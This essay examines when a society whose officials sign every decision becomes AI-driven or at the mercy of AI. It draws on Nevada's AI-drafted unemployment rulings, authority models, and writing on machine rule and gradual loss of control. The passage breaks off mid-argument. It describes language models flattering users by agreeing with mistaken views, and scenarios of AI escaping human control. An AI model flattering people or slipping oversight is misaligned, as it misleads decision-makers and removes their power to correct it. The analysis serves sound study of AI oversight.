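# Whether a society run by human officials can be AI-driven, and where the threshold lies

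## What is claimed when a society is called AI-driven?

An AI-driven society is, loosely, one in which artificial intelligence does more than people do to determine how things turn out. The phrase has no settled meaning. It comes up in debates about algocracy (rule in which algorithms structure or make the decisions that bind people), in the law on automated decisions, and in research on whether humanity could lose control of its own affairs. The hard case is a society in which people still hold every office, as ministers, judges and clerks, and sign every decision, but AI systems supply most of the judgements they sign. Is that society AI-driven, and if so, at what point did it become so?

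A benefits office shows the difficulty on a small scale. When someone loses a claim for unemployment benefit and appeals, a state-employed referee holds a hearing and takes evidence. The referee used to write the decision too, but now software reviews the hearing record, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee signs or refuses to sign. Nevada has built a very similar system. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a March 2026 news report in The Nevada Independent, described a Google-run tool whose rulings would need a referee's sign-off. A later opinion piece in the same outlet said that the state had put the tool into service and that appellants could not opt out.

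Christopher Sewell, the director of the agency, had no doubt that humans decide these appeals. He said that the AI is a tool and that a human reviews everything. Formally that is a good answer, since no ruling goes out without a referee's signature. But when the agency tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, faults that Sewell said the agency had since fixed. A referee who reads the file and catches such a mistake has decided the case. It is much less clear whether a referee who trusts the draft and signs it has done so, and the person who receives the ruling can't tell which kind of referee handled the appeal. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who looked through the contract and security documents, worried that reviewers could trust the tool too much.

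### Four claims in one adjective

Someone who calls a society AI-driven may be claiming any of the following:

1. People in it use AI widely.
2. It depends on AI, so that withdrawing AI would cause serious loss.
3. The outputs of AI systems settle outcomes in it, such as who gets a benefit and who doesn't.
4. AI systems set its aims.

It is easy to slide from one to another, but a society can meet each of these without meeting the next.

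Wide use of AI does not imply dependence on it. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports that a fifth of staffers in American state legislatures said they used AI and another two fifths were considering it. If AI had become unavailable, the legislatures would have carried on, though some bills would presumably have come out later and been worse drafted.

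A society can depend on AI without the AI settling outcomes. Suppose the courts in a country of many languages have dismissed their interpreters and rely on machine translation at every hearing. The courts would stall if the system were switched off, but judges still weigh the evidence and pass the sentences, and a translation system that works properly does not affect how they rule.

In American health insurance, software could decide outcomes without setting aims. Schneier and Sanders describe a federal programme, new in December 2025, that pays vendors to use AI to quickly reject treatment requests considered wasteful. Even if the vendors' software decided nearly all such requests, officials would still have set the aim. Those officials could have chosen the opposite aim because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, AI could equally speed up the approval of necessary care.

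*Human-controllable AI* (2025) draws the same line by naming two powers that people must keep. These are the power to define what an AI system is for and the final say over crucial choices, including the ability to reject or alter the system's output. A society might keep its power to define purposes long after it had given up the final say over particular choices.

The line between settling outcomes and setting aims is less firm than it looks, if Herbert Simon was right about administrative decisions. In *Administrative Behavior*, a study of how organisations decide, Simon (1997) called the choice of final goals a "value judgment" and the carrying out of those goals a "factual judgment", but conceded that problems do not reach an administrator with the two already separated. He gives the example of a recreation department that wants to improve children's health, give them something good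 to do with their free time and prevent delinquency. The head of the department may never explicitly rank these objectives, but he does so implicitly if the programme he runs consists mostly of athletics for adolescent boys.

Software can also take the official's place. For example, a legislature might tell the benefits office to pay everyone who qualifies and to stop fraud. Any way of deciding the doubtful cases fixes how many honest claimants lose out for each cheat the office catches. If software decides those cases, it sets that rate, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. On Simon's reasoning, a system that settles enough outcomes therefore also sets part of the aims, namely how much weight each aim carries against the others.

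The four claims also do not have to become true of a society in a fixed order. A benefits office can let software settle nearly every appeal in the software's first year without depending on it, because the referees who wrote the rulings the year before could do so again.

The claim about outcomes gives the best working definition of an AI-driven society: one in which the outputs of AI systems mainly determine the important outcomes, whoever signs off on them. It is also the claim that makes the hard case difficult. Wide use and dependence are too weak as criteria, since the telephone system would meet both. A definition that required AI to set the aims would be too strong, because it would exclude an office where no official had changed an AI draft in years, as long as a person had originally written its mission statement. "Mainly" and "important" are vague, and any serious test will have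 to define them more precisely.

### The basic terms

The usual definition of an AI system comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. A system that only recommends is as much an AI system as one that decides, so the referee's signature at the benefits office does not take the software outside the definition. The definition also covers both models that learn from data and systems in which engineers wrote down the knowledge by hand, so many older government computer systems would qualify.

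To administer a society is to hold its offices, sign its decisions and answer for them. Simon would have thought this definition left out too much. In his account, decisions are made throughout an organisation, and senior people matter only insofar as they influence what the people below them do, as a fire chief influences the firefighters who hold the hoses. The minimal definition is still useful because it leaves open whether the person who signs has influenced anything.

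*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Different people held the two long before computers. Shareholders have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and the executives in turn often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. In the paper's theory, a subordinate gains real authority by being better informed than the boss. In the benefits office, the referee has formal authority, but it is an open question where real authority lies.

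Delegation means handing a task or decision to another while keeping the right to take it back. Aghion and Tirole use the word for a stronger kind of transfer, after which the boss can no longer overrule. An override occurs when a reviewer changes or rejects what an AI system proposed. The right to override is a matter of formal authority, and an official can have it without ever being able to use it well.

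### Two kinds of threshold

A threshold is a point at which a difference of degree starts to count as a difference of kind. Some thresholds exist whether or not anyone has noticed them. A canoe that leans a little rights itself, but it capsizes if it leans past a certain angle. That angle is a tipping point, and no law can change it. People set other thresholds because they need a line for some purpose. A person is no wiser on their eighteenth birthday than the day before, but the law needs a rule for who may sign a contract, and a fixed age works better than assessing everyone's maturity.

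The law on automated decisions contains thresholds set to serve a purpose. California's governor signed a bill known as the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. According to *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, employers may not, from July 2027, rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and where they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other relevant information. The legislators chose primary reliance as a threshold because they wanted a duty to begin somewhere, not because a workplace changes abruptly at that point. The definition of AI is similar. The OECD admits that AI and other software lie on a continuum with no clear red line between them, but its member countries agreed on a definition anyway.

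People who argue over whether a society has become AI-driven may be looking for either of two thresholds. One is the point at which the society counts as mainly driven by AI. Somebody has to choose where "mainly" begins, and it is no objection that they could have chosen differently. The other is a point past which the society could no longer take back control of its decisions. Whether such a point exists is a question of fact, and if it does, it need not coincide with the first.

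### Two answers that are too short

The fact that human officials sign every decision can't alone settle whether a society is AI-driven. A signature fixes who is accountable, and the right to say no has value even if nobody has used it lately. But signing is only the last step. Whoever prepares a decision selects the facts, chooses which options appear and ranks one of them first. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems which structure people's choices in this way in effect function as decision-makers, even where humans formally keep the final authority. That goes too far as a general rule, since some reviewers do change what they are given.

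*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) calls the most lopsided form of this arrangement the Minotaur. In it, AI drives the working logic while people supervise, handle exceptions, keep a formal override and remain accountable. One example is a hospital where an AI system sets the default order in which patients are seen and clinicians have limited power to change it. The paper warns that leaders of such organisations may believe human oversight is still strong when it no longer is.

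Influence and dependence, however great, do not amount to rule. Electricity is in every office, and a modern city could not do without it for a month. Nobody calls it a ruler, because the current that lights a courtroom is the same whether the judge convicts or acquits. The comparison does not settle the question for AI, though, because a ruling drafted by AI supports a particular verdict.

A pension formula gives the sceptic a better comparison. It has content too, and it settles every pension in the country, yet we say that the legislators who wrote it decided what pensioners get. The sceptic can argue that we should say the same of the people who built or bought the AI system. The OECD's explanation gives this some support, since it holds that an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development. But it also says that when a system picks up its objectives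 from training data, the engineer may not know what they are. When the member countries revised their definition in 2023, they removed the words "human-defined" before "objectives". The legislators can work out what their formula will pay a given widow, whereas the person who started a trained system's development may never have chosen its result, or even foreseen it.

### What hangs on the answer

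The first issue is who is responsible. *What is AI?* deliberately leaves liability out of its definition of AI and says that it ultimately rests with humans. This leaves open which humans are liable. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) stresses that whenever an AI system makes decisions, some organisation decided to use it for that task. It adds that the organisation seldom makes all the relevant choices about the system, many of which were made before the purchase. In the benefits office, the vendor, the agency and the referee can therefore each blame the others.

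There is even a legal risk that no one has made a decision. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer a letter, generated from a computer template, that on a natural reading accepted a lump sum in full settlement of his tax and the interest on it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held, by two judges to one, that the tax office had never decided to do so. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the letter was only the expression. The case concerned a letter, not a review of software's proposals, so it does not govern the benefits office. But it shows that a court can rule that an official letter is not a decision if no official reached the conclusion it states.

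Dina Neal, a Nevada state senator, complained that the state was contracting away citizens' rights without their consent or knowledge. Schneier and Sanders make a similar point about AI in American government as a whole, which they say has arrived largely without notice. They add that a judge may not be required to disclose that he consulted an AI while drafting an opinion.

Elections raise a harder problem. Voters control a government by replacing the people in it. If software decides the outcomes and stays in place when the officials leave, an election changes who signs the decisions but may change little else. Voters would still have control if the winners could give the software new aims and thereby change the outcomes. Elections can therefore still work when many decisions are automated, as long as people set the aims, but they would be seriously weakened if people lost control of the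 aims too.

Last, the answer affects when to act. Schneier and Sanders do not expect Americans to be fully governed by AI anytime soon, but say that they are already governed with it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a reason not to wait for full government by AI. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, even if no AI gains control in their place. They also treat control as relative to a person or group and to a level, so the agency that bought the appeals software may be getting just what it wanted while the claimant has lost control of his own case. Under so broad a definition, as they say, the potential for losing control has existed for a long time. The definition alone is therefore not enough to identify when AI has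 made the difference.

Skip Daly, another Nevada senator, put the practical worry more simply: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If he is right, no single step will seem like the one to object to. Legislators who suspect there is a tipping point but can't locate it can still set a limit well short of it, as engineers set a load limit for a bridge without first finding out what weight would collapse it.

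## When does dependence on AI become being at its mercy?

The danger is that a society ends up at the mercy of AI, meaning that it depends on AI systems and can no longer, in practice, refuse or correct what they produce, or replace them. Dependence alone does not amount to rule, as the case of electricity showed. Writers have disagreed since the 1860s about what else is needed to turn dependence into subjection.

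### Where earlier writers drew the line

In June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler claimed that machines were evolving far faster than animals and would one day rule the world. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, that proved human servitude had begun. The letter is half a joke, but it implies that dependence on machines becomes servitude once people can't give them up.

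That test is too broad. No populous country could give up the plough without starving, but it would be strange to conclude that ploughs govern it. Butler mistook a sign of dependence for slavery. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country carry out the destruction but spare any machine that has been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they reach through a series of compromises. People who can negotiate over which machines to keep are not as helpless as Butler claimed in his letter.

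E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is a closer example. Its characters live in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and beds. They depend on it completely from the start, but become less able to do anything about it as the story goes on. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and nearly everyone accepts this quietly. When Vashti, one of the characters, complains about faults in the music, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises to fix them shortly. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that she can only do so through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. Each worker knows one part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. People get used to the faults until the beds fail to appear and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair.

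In Forster's "The Machine Stops", human beings hold office to the end. The Central Committee announces each new development, but the narrator remarks that it no more caused them than kings caused the wars of their time. In theory, the Machine is still a human tool. It kills people by breaking down, not out of malice.

A few decades later, the Dominican friar Père Dubarle described a different way of losing the power to refuse. He reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, under a headline about a coming "governing machine" (Triclot, 2010, *La machine à gouverner*), and Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (revised 1954). Dubarle imagined a state that gathers data on production, markets and opinion and works out its best move, much as a chess program does. It would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everyone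 else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. It would not have to use violence, and people could still refuse, but hardly anyone would accept the consequences.

Dubarle did not think such a machine was near, because people change the rules of social life while they play. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American election. He thought the machine's predictions could stay stable only if a skilled player exploited an ignorant public, or if people had enough goodwill to refer their decisions to a few privileged players for the sake of stability. The second condition is more unsettling because decent people could meet it.

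In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he had come to worry that they might do so too late. Machines that learned to play checkers could already beat the person who programmed them after ten to twenty hours of training. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he found out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have shut the factory at any time in those months, but he did not know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so he can't stand up. An official with full authority to override a system is in a similar position if he learns of a problem only after it has done harm.

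In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner added that people may stop wanting to correct their machines because they adjust their ends to suit the means they have. He called this "reverse adaptation". A benefits agency might begin by wanting fair rulings, buy software that produces quick ones, and after some years judge itself by how many cases it closes a day, so that nobody there sees anything to correct. Winner suggested a milder version of Butler's remedy, in which people disconnect from particular systems for a time to find out how those systems had been affecting them.

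The later idea of algocracy is slightly different. The sociologist A. Aneesh, who studied programmers in India working for American firms, introduced the word in *Virtual Migration* (2006). A bureaucracy controls its staff by teaching them rules and punishing breaches. Under algocracy, workers can take only the actions programmed into their software, so they have no rules to break. A clerk can't grant an exception, for example, if the software has no option for one. The philosopher John Danaher brought the idea into political theory in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that people should be able to understand and take part in the procedures for making public decisions, and that relying on algorithms threatens both, even if it improves the decisions.

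Neither account requires dependence. Even if the clerk's office could go back to paper forms within a week, the clerk would still have no box to tick today. Algocracy is therefore more relevant to whether a society is AI-driven than to whether it is at the mercy of AI.

### The drift argument

The best-known argument that dependence can turn into subjection without anyone intending it comes from a murderer. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology, set it out in a manifesto that *The Washington Post* printed in 1995. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted it in Wired's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), and saw some merit in the reasoning. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on this one extract, although Joy's main concern was technology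 that copies itself. The argument can be judged apart from its author, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines come to do everything better than people can.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Running society becomes so complex that people can't make the necessary decisions competently.
4. By then, people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.
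5. People therefore have no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions, which puts the machines in effective control.

The argument is troubling because no one has to act badly for it to hold. On this account, humanity "might easily permit itself to drift" into such a position without people voluntarily giving up power or machines seizing it. Every step could be sensible, as when an agency buys software because it gets more appeals right.

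The opening assumption is stronger than the argument needs. People will hand over decisions to a machine that is better at just those decisions, or that is cheaper and seems no worse, so the drift could begin long before machines surpass people at everything.

*Bill Joy's Fears*, an undated web page that answers Joy premise by premise, objects that it is too late to worry about drifting into dependence on machines because civilisation already depends on them. It gives the word processor used to write the page as a small example. Civilisation does depend on machines, but the passage in Wired makes a stronger claim, about dependence so deep that people must accept the machines' decisions, and a word processor does not make any that its user has to accept.

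Step 2 describes a tendency, and societies sometimes reverse course. *The Invisible Future*, which contains a reply to Joy, recalls that Einstein and Oppenheimer, neither of them a Luddite, warned about nuclear technology. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 and shut its last reactors in 2023, which shows that a country can withdraw from a technology it relies on heavily. But Germany had other power stations and gave itself more than a decade, and the withdrawal would have been much harder without them.

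The weakest step is the one from 4 to 5. People who can't switch off all the machines may still be able to reject some of their decisions. A city can't do without electricity, but its government can still refuse a price rise or prosecute the supplier. Step 3 doesn't justify this step either. Most people could not design a bridge, yet they can see that one has collapsed and can pay a rival engineer to inspect the others. Short of switching a system off, people can correct it, confine it to certain tasks, have a different system check it, or buy another one.

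A defender of the argument has to add that drift also removes these intermediate powers, and there are reasons to think it could. Wiener's factory owner learns too late, and nobody in Forster's world understands enough to mend the Machine. People who no longer do a job may lose the skill to judge it, and a firm that pauses to check its AI may lose customers to one that doesn't. But these claims depend on circumstances and may hold in air traffic control but not in tax collection. The drift argument shows that people could lose control without anyone deciding that they should, but not that dependence always ends that way.

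### Power, dependence and domination

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the link between dependence and power an exact form in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and held that it equals B's dependence on A:

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends on A more the more B wants something that A controls, and less the more easily B could get it elsewhere. Suppose a landowner has the only well in a village. If someone digs a second well, the landowner loses power, even though the villagers need water as much as before.

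If the landowner also needs the villagers to bring in his harvest, they have power over him too. Emerson called the relation balanced when each side depends equally on the other. He listed four ways an unbalanced relation may become balanced. The weaker side can care less about what the stronger side provides, find another source, give the stronger side more reason to value the relation, or join with others so that the stronger side has no alternative to them. For a benefits agency that depends on a software vendor, these would mean accepting slower appeals, hiring a second vendor, becoming a customer whose approval the vendor values, or bargaining jointly with other states.

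Emerson's theory measures power but gives no criterion for when power becomes objectionable. By his equation, anyone who depends on someone else is under some power. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a criterion in *Republicanism* (1997), which defines freedom as the absence of domination. On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions, even if it never does interfere. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any time.

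Pettit also distinguishes domination from interference. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, to be returned only at 24 hours' notice. If the drinker begs for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes but does not dominate, because the drinker set the terms and can end them tomorrow. In the same way, a society could let AI overrule its officials on most days without being at AI's mercy, provided it kept the power to change the arrangement.

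Together, the two theories yield the conditions under which dependence becomes mercy. Emerson traces dependence to how much people want something and how few other sources they have, so they can escape it by getting the thing elsewhere or by going without. Pettit describes how people can live with a power that they can't escape, which is to control it. People are at the mercy of whatever they depend on when all of these fail:

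- **No substitute.** They can't get what they need from anyone else in time.
- **No affordable exit.** They can't do without it at a price that they could bear.
- **No power to correct.** They can't find out that it has gone wrong and force a change before the harm is done.

One way out is enough to prevent subjection if it works in practice. Vashti's right to complain would not count, because it never forces anyone to change anything. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects definitions of control, one of which includes the ability to regain control as well as to retain it. The power to correct should include both too. An agency that discovers a fault in March and gets its vendor to fix it in April may have lost control for a month, but it was not at the vendor's mercy.

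All three conditions are matters of degree, and somebody has to judge how much of a burden is bearable. But much of the evidence is factual, such as whether the referees in a benefits office could write all of its rulings themselves next month.

### The grid, the surgeon and the sole supplier

Few households could live without electricity for long, and few have any substitute for the grid beyond a generator and some fuel. The power to correct protects them, and they exercise it together through regulators, courts and elections. If a foreign army seized the grid's control room, households would need the grid no more than they did the day before, but they would now be at the army's mercy.

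A single household can't control the grid and relies on others to act for it. If they won't, the household is at the grid's mercy, even though its society controls the grid.

A patient under general anaesthetic meets all three conditions for a few hours, and it is natural to say that he is in the surgeon's hands. He accepts this, though he may never have understood the operation, because he chose the surgeon, colleagues in the operating theatre can step in, and a court can award damages for negligence. It follows that people can use AI whose reasoning they can't follow without being at its mercy, so long as they can get an independent second opinion. A second AI system that learned from the same data might not provide one, because it might make the same mistake.

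A car maker that buys a vital part from a sole supplier has no substitute. If the supplier sells to no one else, however, each firm could ruin the other. This mutual dependence gives the car maker power to correct its supplier, since it can use the threat of ruin to demand better parts. Butler wrote that machines would similarly need people to feed and repair them, so people could reasonably expect to be treated kindly, as they treat their horses and dogs. But those animals are in the position of Pettit's slave, since they live well only while their keepers find them useful.

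Unlike a supplier, AI software that drafts rulings does not depend on its users' business, so by Emerson's account they have no power over it. They do have power over the firm that sells it, but only while the firm needs their money.

### Why the two notions come apart

AI may or may not settle most important outcomes in a society, and in either case the society may or may not be at the mercy of AI.

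| | At the mercy of AI | Not at the mercy of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-driven** | The underground world of *The Machine Stops* | A country where software rules on most tax, benefit and licence cases, but ministries can change it and keep enough trained staff to take over |
| **Not AI-driven** | A country whose judges reach every verdict but whose courts can't sit without one foreign firm's translation system | American state legislatures where some staff use AI in their work |

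Forster's Machine belongs in this table because it does more than supply air and food. For example, it decides who may die, and has refused Vashti's requests for euthanasia, while the Central Committee still makes announcements. The legislatures are also an easy case, since their staff could go back to working without AI.

The country with automated ministries is in the drinker's position. On an ordinary day, software determines what nearly everyone pays and receives, and officials sign whatever it produces. But parliament could still change the rule for widows' pensions and see different payments by the end of the month. If it disliked the whole arrangement, it could hand the cases back to staff who know how to decide them. The people have therefore not lost control of their country, though they may have good reasons to object to being governed this way, including Danaher's concern about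 participation and understanding.

In the courts that dismissed their interpreters, AI translates but doesn't settle the verdicts. Suppose that no other system covers the country's languages, that training new interpreters would take years, and that the foreign firm supplying the system is beyond the reach of the country's law. The firm could then triple its price, or threaten to withdraw the service during the trial of one of its own executives. Even if it never did either, the judges would still have reason to keep the firm happy, as Pettit argues of people who live under a kindly master.

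The number of decisions AI makes therefore does not show whether a society is at AI's mercy. The courts would score near zero on that measure, and the automated ministries near the maximum. A government that halved its automated decisions might be no safer if it kept the one system it could not replace.

### At whose mercy?

The three conditions describe what people cannot do but leave open who holds power over them as a result, which is disputed.

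Those who think AI itself would dominate people must answer Pettit's argument that only an agent, whether a person or an organised group, can dominate, and that a mere system or network can't. Sailors are at the mercy of the sea, but the sea doesn't dominate them, because it has no will. If AI has no will either, it may endanger people without ruling them. *The Digital Gorilla* replies that a will is irrelevant. It classes some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, based on what the systems do, and leaves open whether they are conscious. It argues that states and enterprises count as actors because of their position and effects, not because they have human qualities.

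This reply is hard to dismiss, but the paper's examples, systems that screen job applicants and determine loan approvals, don't quite support it. A bank that dislikes its loan system's approvals can usually reset or replace the system, and in that case the bank still has the power over applicants.

The case that people are at the mercy of AI itself is stronger where nobody could control the system. Wiener compared the problem to slavery. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible, and clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman owners. Yampolskiy argues that no one will be able to control advanced AI fully. If he is right, future systems may not reliably follow anyone's orders. But he deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts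 that people can fully control a program as simple as one that plays tic-tac-toe, so his argument does not show that anyone is at the mercy of software that drafts benefit rulings.

Others hold that people would be at the mercy of whoever configures the AI. Wiener held this view in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He feared that some people would use machines like Dubarle's governing machine to tighten their control over everyone else, though he thought the machine itself was far too crude to take control of humanity. Kaczynski also predicted in his manifesto that if people did keep control of the machines, a tiny elite would control the large systems. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) applies the idea to companies that use AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. He argues that office politics would continue with such agents, but leverage would shift to whoever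 sets their objectives and permissions. Shariff is an independent researcher and has not yet tested the methods he proposes for measuring authority, but the mechanism is easy to see in a benefits office. If a vendor's engineer makes the software slightly stricter about missing documents, hundreds of people may lose their appeals even though no legislator has changed the law and no referee has changed their mind.

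This position is useful in practice because it lets us identify someone to hold accountable. But a person can configure a system, and so have power over the people it affects, without knowing or choosing what it will do to them. Wiener himself abandoned his reassurance about crude machines, and by 1960 he was arguing that machines could transcend some of their designers' limitations.

The political theorist David Runciman would focus on the organisation behind the engineer. In *The Handover* (2023), he treats states and corporations as artificial agents that people built centuries before computers. He takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. States and corporations consist of people but can outlive and overrule any of them, and people long ago gave them power over war, money and work. On this view, AI enters a world that artificial agents already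 run, and much depends on how states and corporations use it. Wiener had made a similar point about "machines of flesh and blood", his term for bureaus, armies and corporations that use human beings as cogs and levers.

Runciman's view explains why it can be futile to blame whoever configures the system. If an engineer refuses to make the software stricter, the company can hire one who will. But the view risks making AI look like nothing new. States and corporations have always needed people to carry out their orders, and by Emerson's equation that need gave those people power. Clerks could work slowly, leak documents or go on strike, and soldiers could refuse to fire. A state that replaces its clerks with software no longer has to consider what they will tolerate. AI may then leave people at the mercy of the state by removing a check that nobody had to write into a constitution. This possibility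 is also part of the argument that humanity could be disempowered gradually.

The answer can vary from case to case, depending on who has the power to correct the system. If a vendor's engineers could change the outcomes next week and nobody outside could stop them, people are at the engineers' mercy. If the engineers could make only the changes the company would tolerate, the company holds the power. People are at the mercy of AI itself only if no person or organisation could change the outcomes, and then it makes little difference to them whether the system has a will. The remedies also differ. A court can fine a company and voters can dismiss a minister, but neither can do anything about a system nobody can correct until somebody learns to correct it or live without it.

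## How can the person who signs a decision stop being the one who makes it?

The power to correct a system is of little use to an official who can't tell when it has gone wrong. In 1997, Aghion and Tirole based their distinction between formal and real authority on a mathematical model of this problem. They were writing about companies, but the model also fits a referee who signs rulings drafted by software.

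### The boss who doesn't know

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look the same, and at least one would do so much damage that neither would choose blindly. Each then puts some effort into finding out what the projects would bring. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, while the agent learns everything with probability e and otherwise nothing. The agent makes a proposal, which the principal may accept or overrule.

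If the principal has learned the facts, she chooses the project that is best for her, whatever the agent proposed. If only the agent has learned them, she accepts his proposal, because she can expect to gain something from his favourite project, while a choice of her own would be a gamble. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. The agent therefore has real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability

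(1 − E)e

Suppose a referee studies one appeal in twenty closely enough to form her own view (E = 0.05), and the software thoroughly analyzes 95% of them (e = 0.95). The referee then settles 5% of the appeals, and the software settles 95% of the rest, which is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90% of the total. If she studied twice as many, the software would still settle more than 85%.

In the remaining 5% or so, nobody knows the answer. The agent in the model admits his ignorance in such cases, and nothing happens. Drafting software, however, may produce an equally fluent ruling whether or not it has picked up the relevant facts. If so, the referee will sign the drafts in these cases too, and the software's output will decide 95% of the appeals.

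These numbers probably exaggerate the software's share in an office like Nevada's, where the referee has held the hearing and knows much about the case before she sees a draft. E would be much lower if the agency passed the drafts to staff who had not attended the hearing. Aghion and Tirole mention external thesis examiners, who get involved only when the thesis arrives and by then usually have to accept it.

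### Trust and checking

An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal because their interests overlap. The model measures the overlap with a number α, between 0 and 1. If the agent gets his favourite project, the principal can expect a fraction α of B, the profit that her own favourite would have brought. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With the numbers above, this comes to 86% of B if α is 0.9 and 50% if α is 0.5. The agent settles 90% of the cases either way. How closely their interests agree determines how much the principal loses by following him, but not whether she follows him, as long as α is above zero.

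How often the agent is informed affects how hard his boss tries to learn the facts herself. If she relies on him alone, she can expect αeB. If she knows the facts, she gets B, so learning them is worth (1 − αe)B to her. With α at 0.9, that is 55% of B when the agent is informed half the time, but less than 15% when he is informed 95% of the time. As the agent improves, his boss has less reason to check, so he gains real authority both because he knows more and because she knows less.

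Overload and urgency have a similar effect. A principal with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and one who must decide quickly makes only a brief check, or signs without checking if α is high enough. An agency that buys software to clear a backlog is likely to be both overloaded and rushed.

Aghion and Tirole argued that subordinates work harder on proposals when they don't expect the boss to overrule them. Software works the same whether or not a referee reads the file. An office that stops checking its software therefore saves the referee's time, but gets none of the extra initiative that, in their model, could justify the loss of control.

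The idea of shared interests also needs some adjustment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they may still behave in ways nobody wanted. Drafting software gains nothing when a claimant loses. The test is therefore whether the software was built to produce the results the official wants. Someone other than the official may have specified its intended results, which is why Shariff looks for power in whoever configures the agent.

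Even an ignorant principal has some power, because she can refuse to sign until the agent produces evidence that rules out the proposals that could harm her. A referee who can't judge a whole draft could still insist on proof that the claimant received notice of the hearing. This works only for facts she can verify once the agent presents them.

### The Chancellor Trap

Officials who know that a proposal is bad can rarely overrule it as freely as the basic model assumes. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that Chinese emperors kept the right to decide while the people who handled their information and paperwork came to govern, and that AI could displace today's officials in the same way. The underlying weakness is a verification gap, the difference between what a ruler must approve and what he can check.

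In 207 BC, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept silent, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer secretly prosecuted. The court learned that it was dangerous to contradict him, and the emperor could no longer count on anyone to tell him the truth.

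For Niu, the AI counterpart is training language models on human ratings. People score a model's answers, and training makes highly scored kinds of answer more likely. If the raters like to hear that they are right, training produces a model that flatters, and researchers have found models agreeing with users' mistaken views. A model may therefore tell a minister that her favourite policy will work, whether or not it will. The parallel is loose because Zhao Gao's courtiers flattered a chancellor who had plans of his own, whereas a flattering model repeats what its user already thinks. The minister misses a correction she needed, but she still makes the decision.

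The people who work with the software are better described as having a reason not to disagree with it. As Niu points out, an official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it into an error can point to its reliability. This fits a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model in which reversing a choice harms the principal, who therefore lets it stand unless keeping it would do more harm. A referee who fears blame will likewise sign a draft that is wrong unless the error is outrageous.

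The Tang emperors lost control of what information reached them. After the An Lushan rebellion of the 750s, they needed to get orders to regional commanders faster than the regular bureaucracy could deliver them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time these eunuchs, the commissioners for privy affairs, gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others. This let them influence the emperor's decisions without forging anything. For example, they could hold back news of a famine until he had approved a military campaign.

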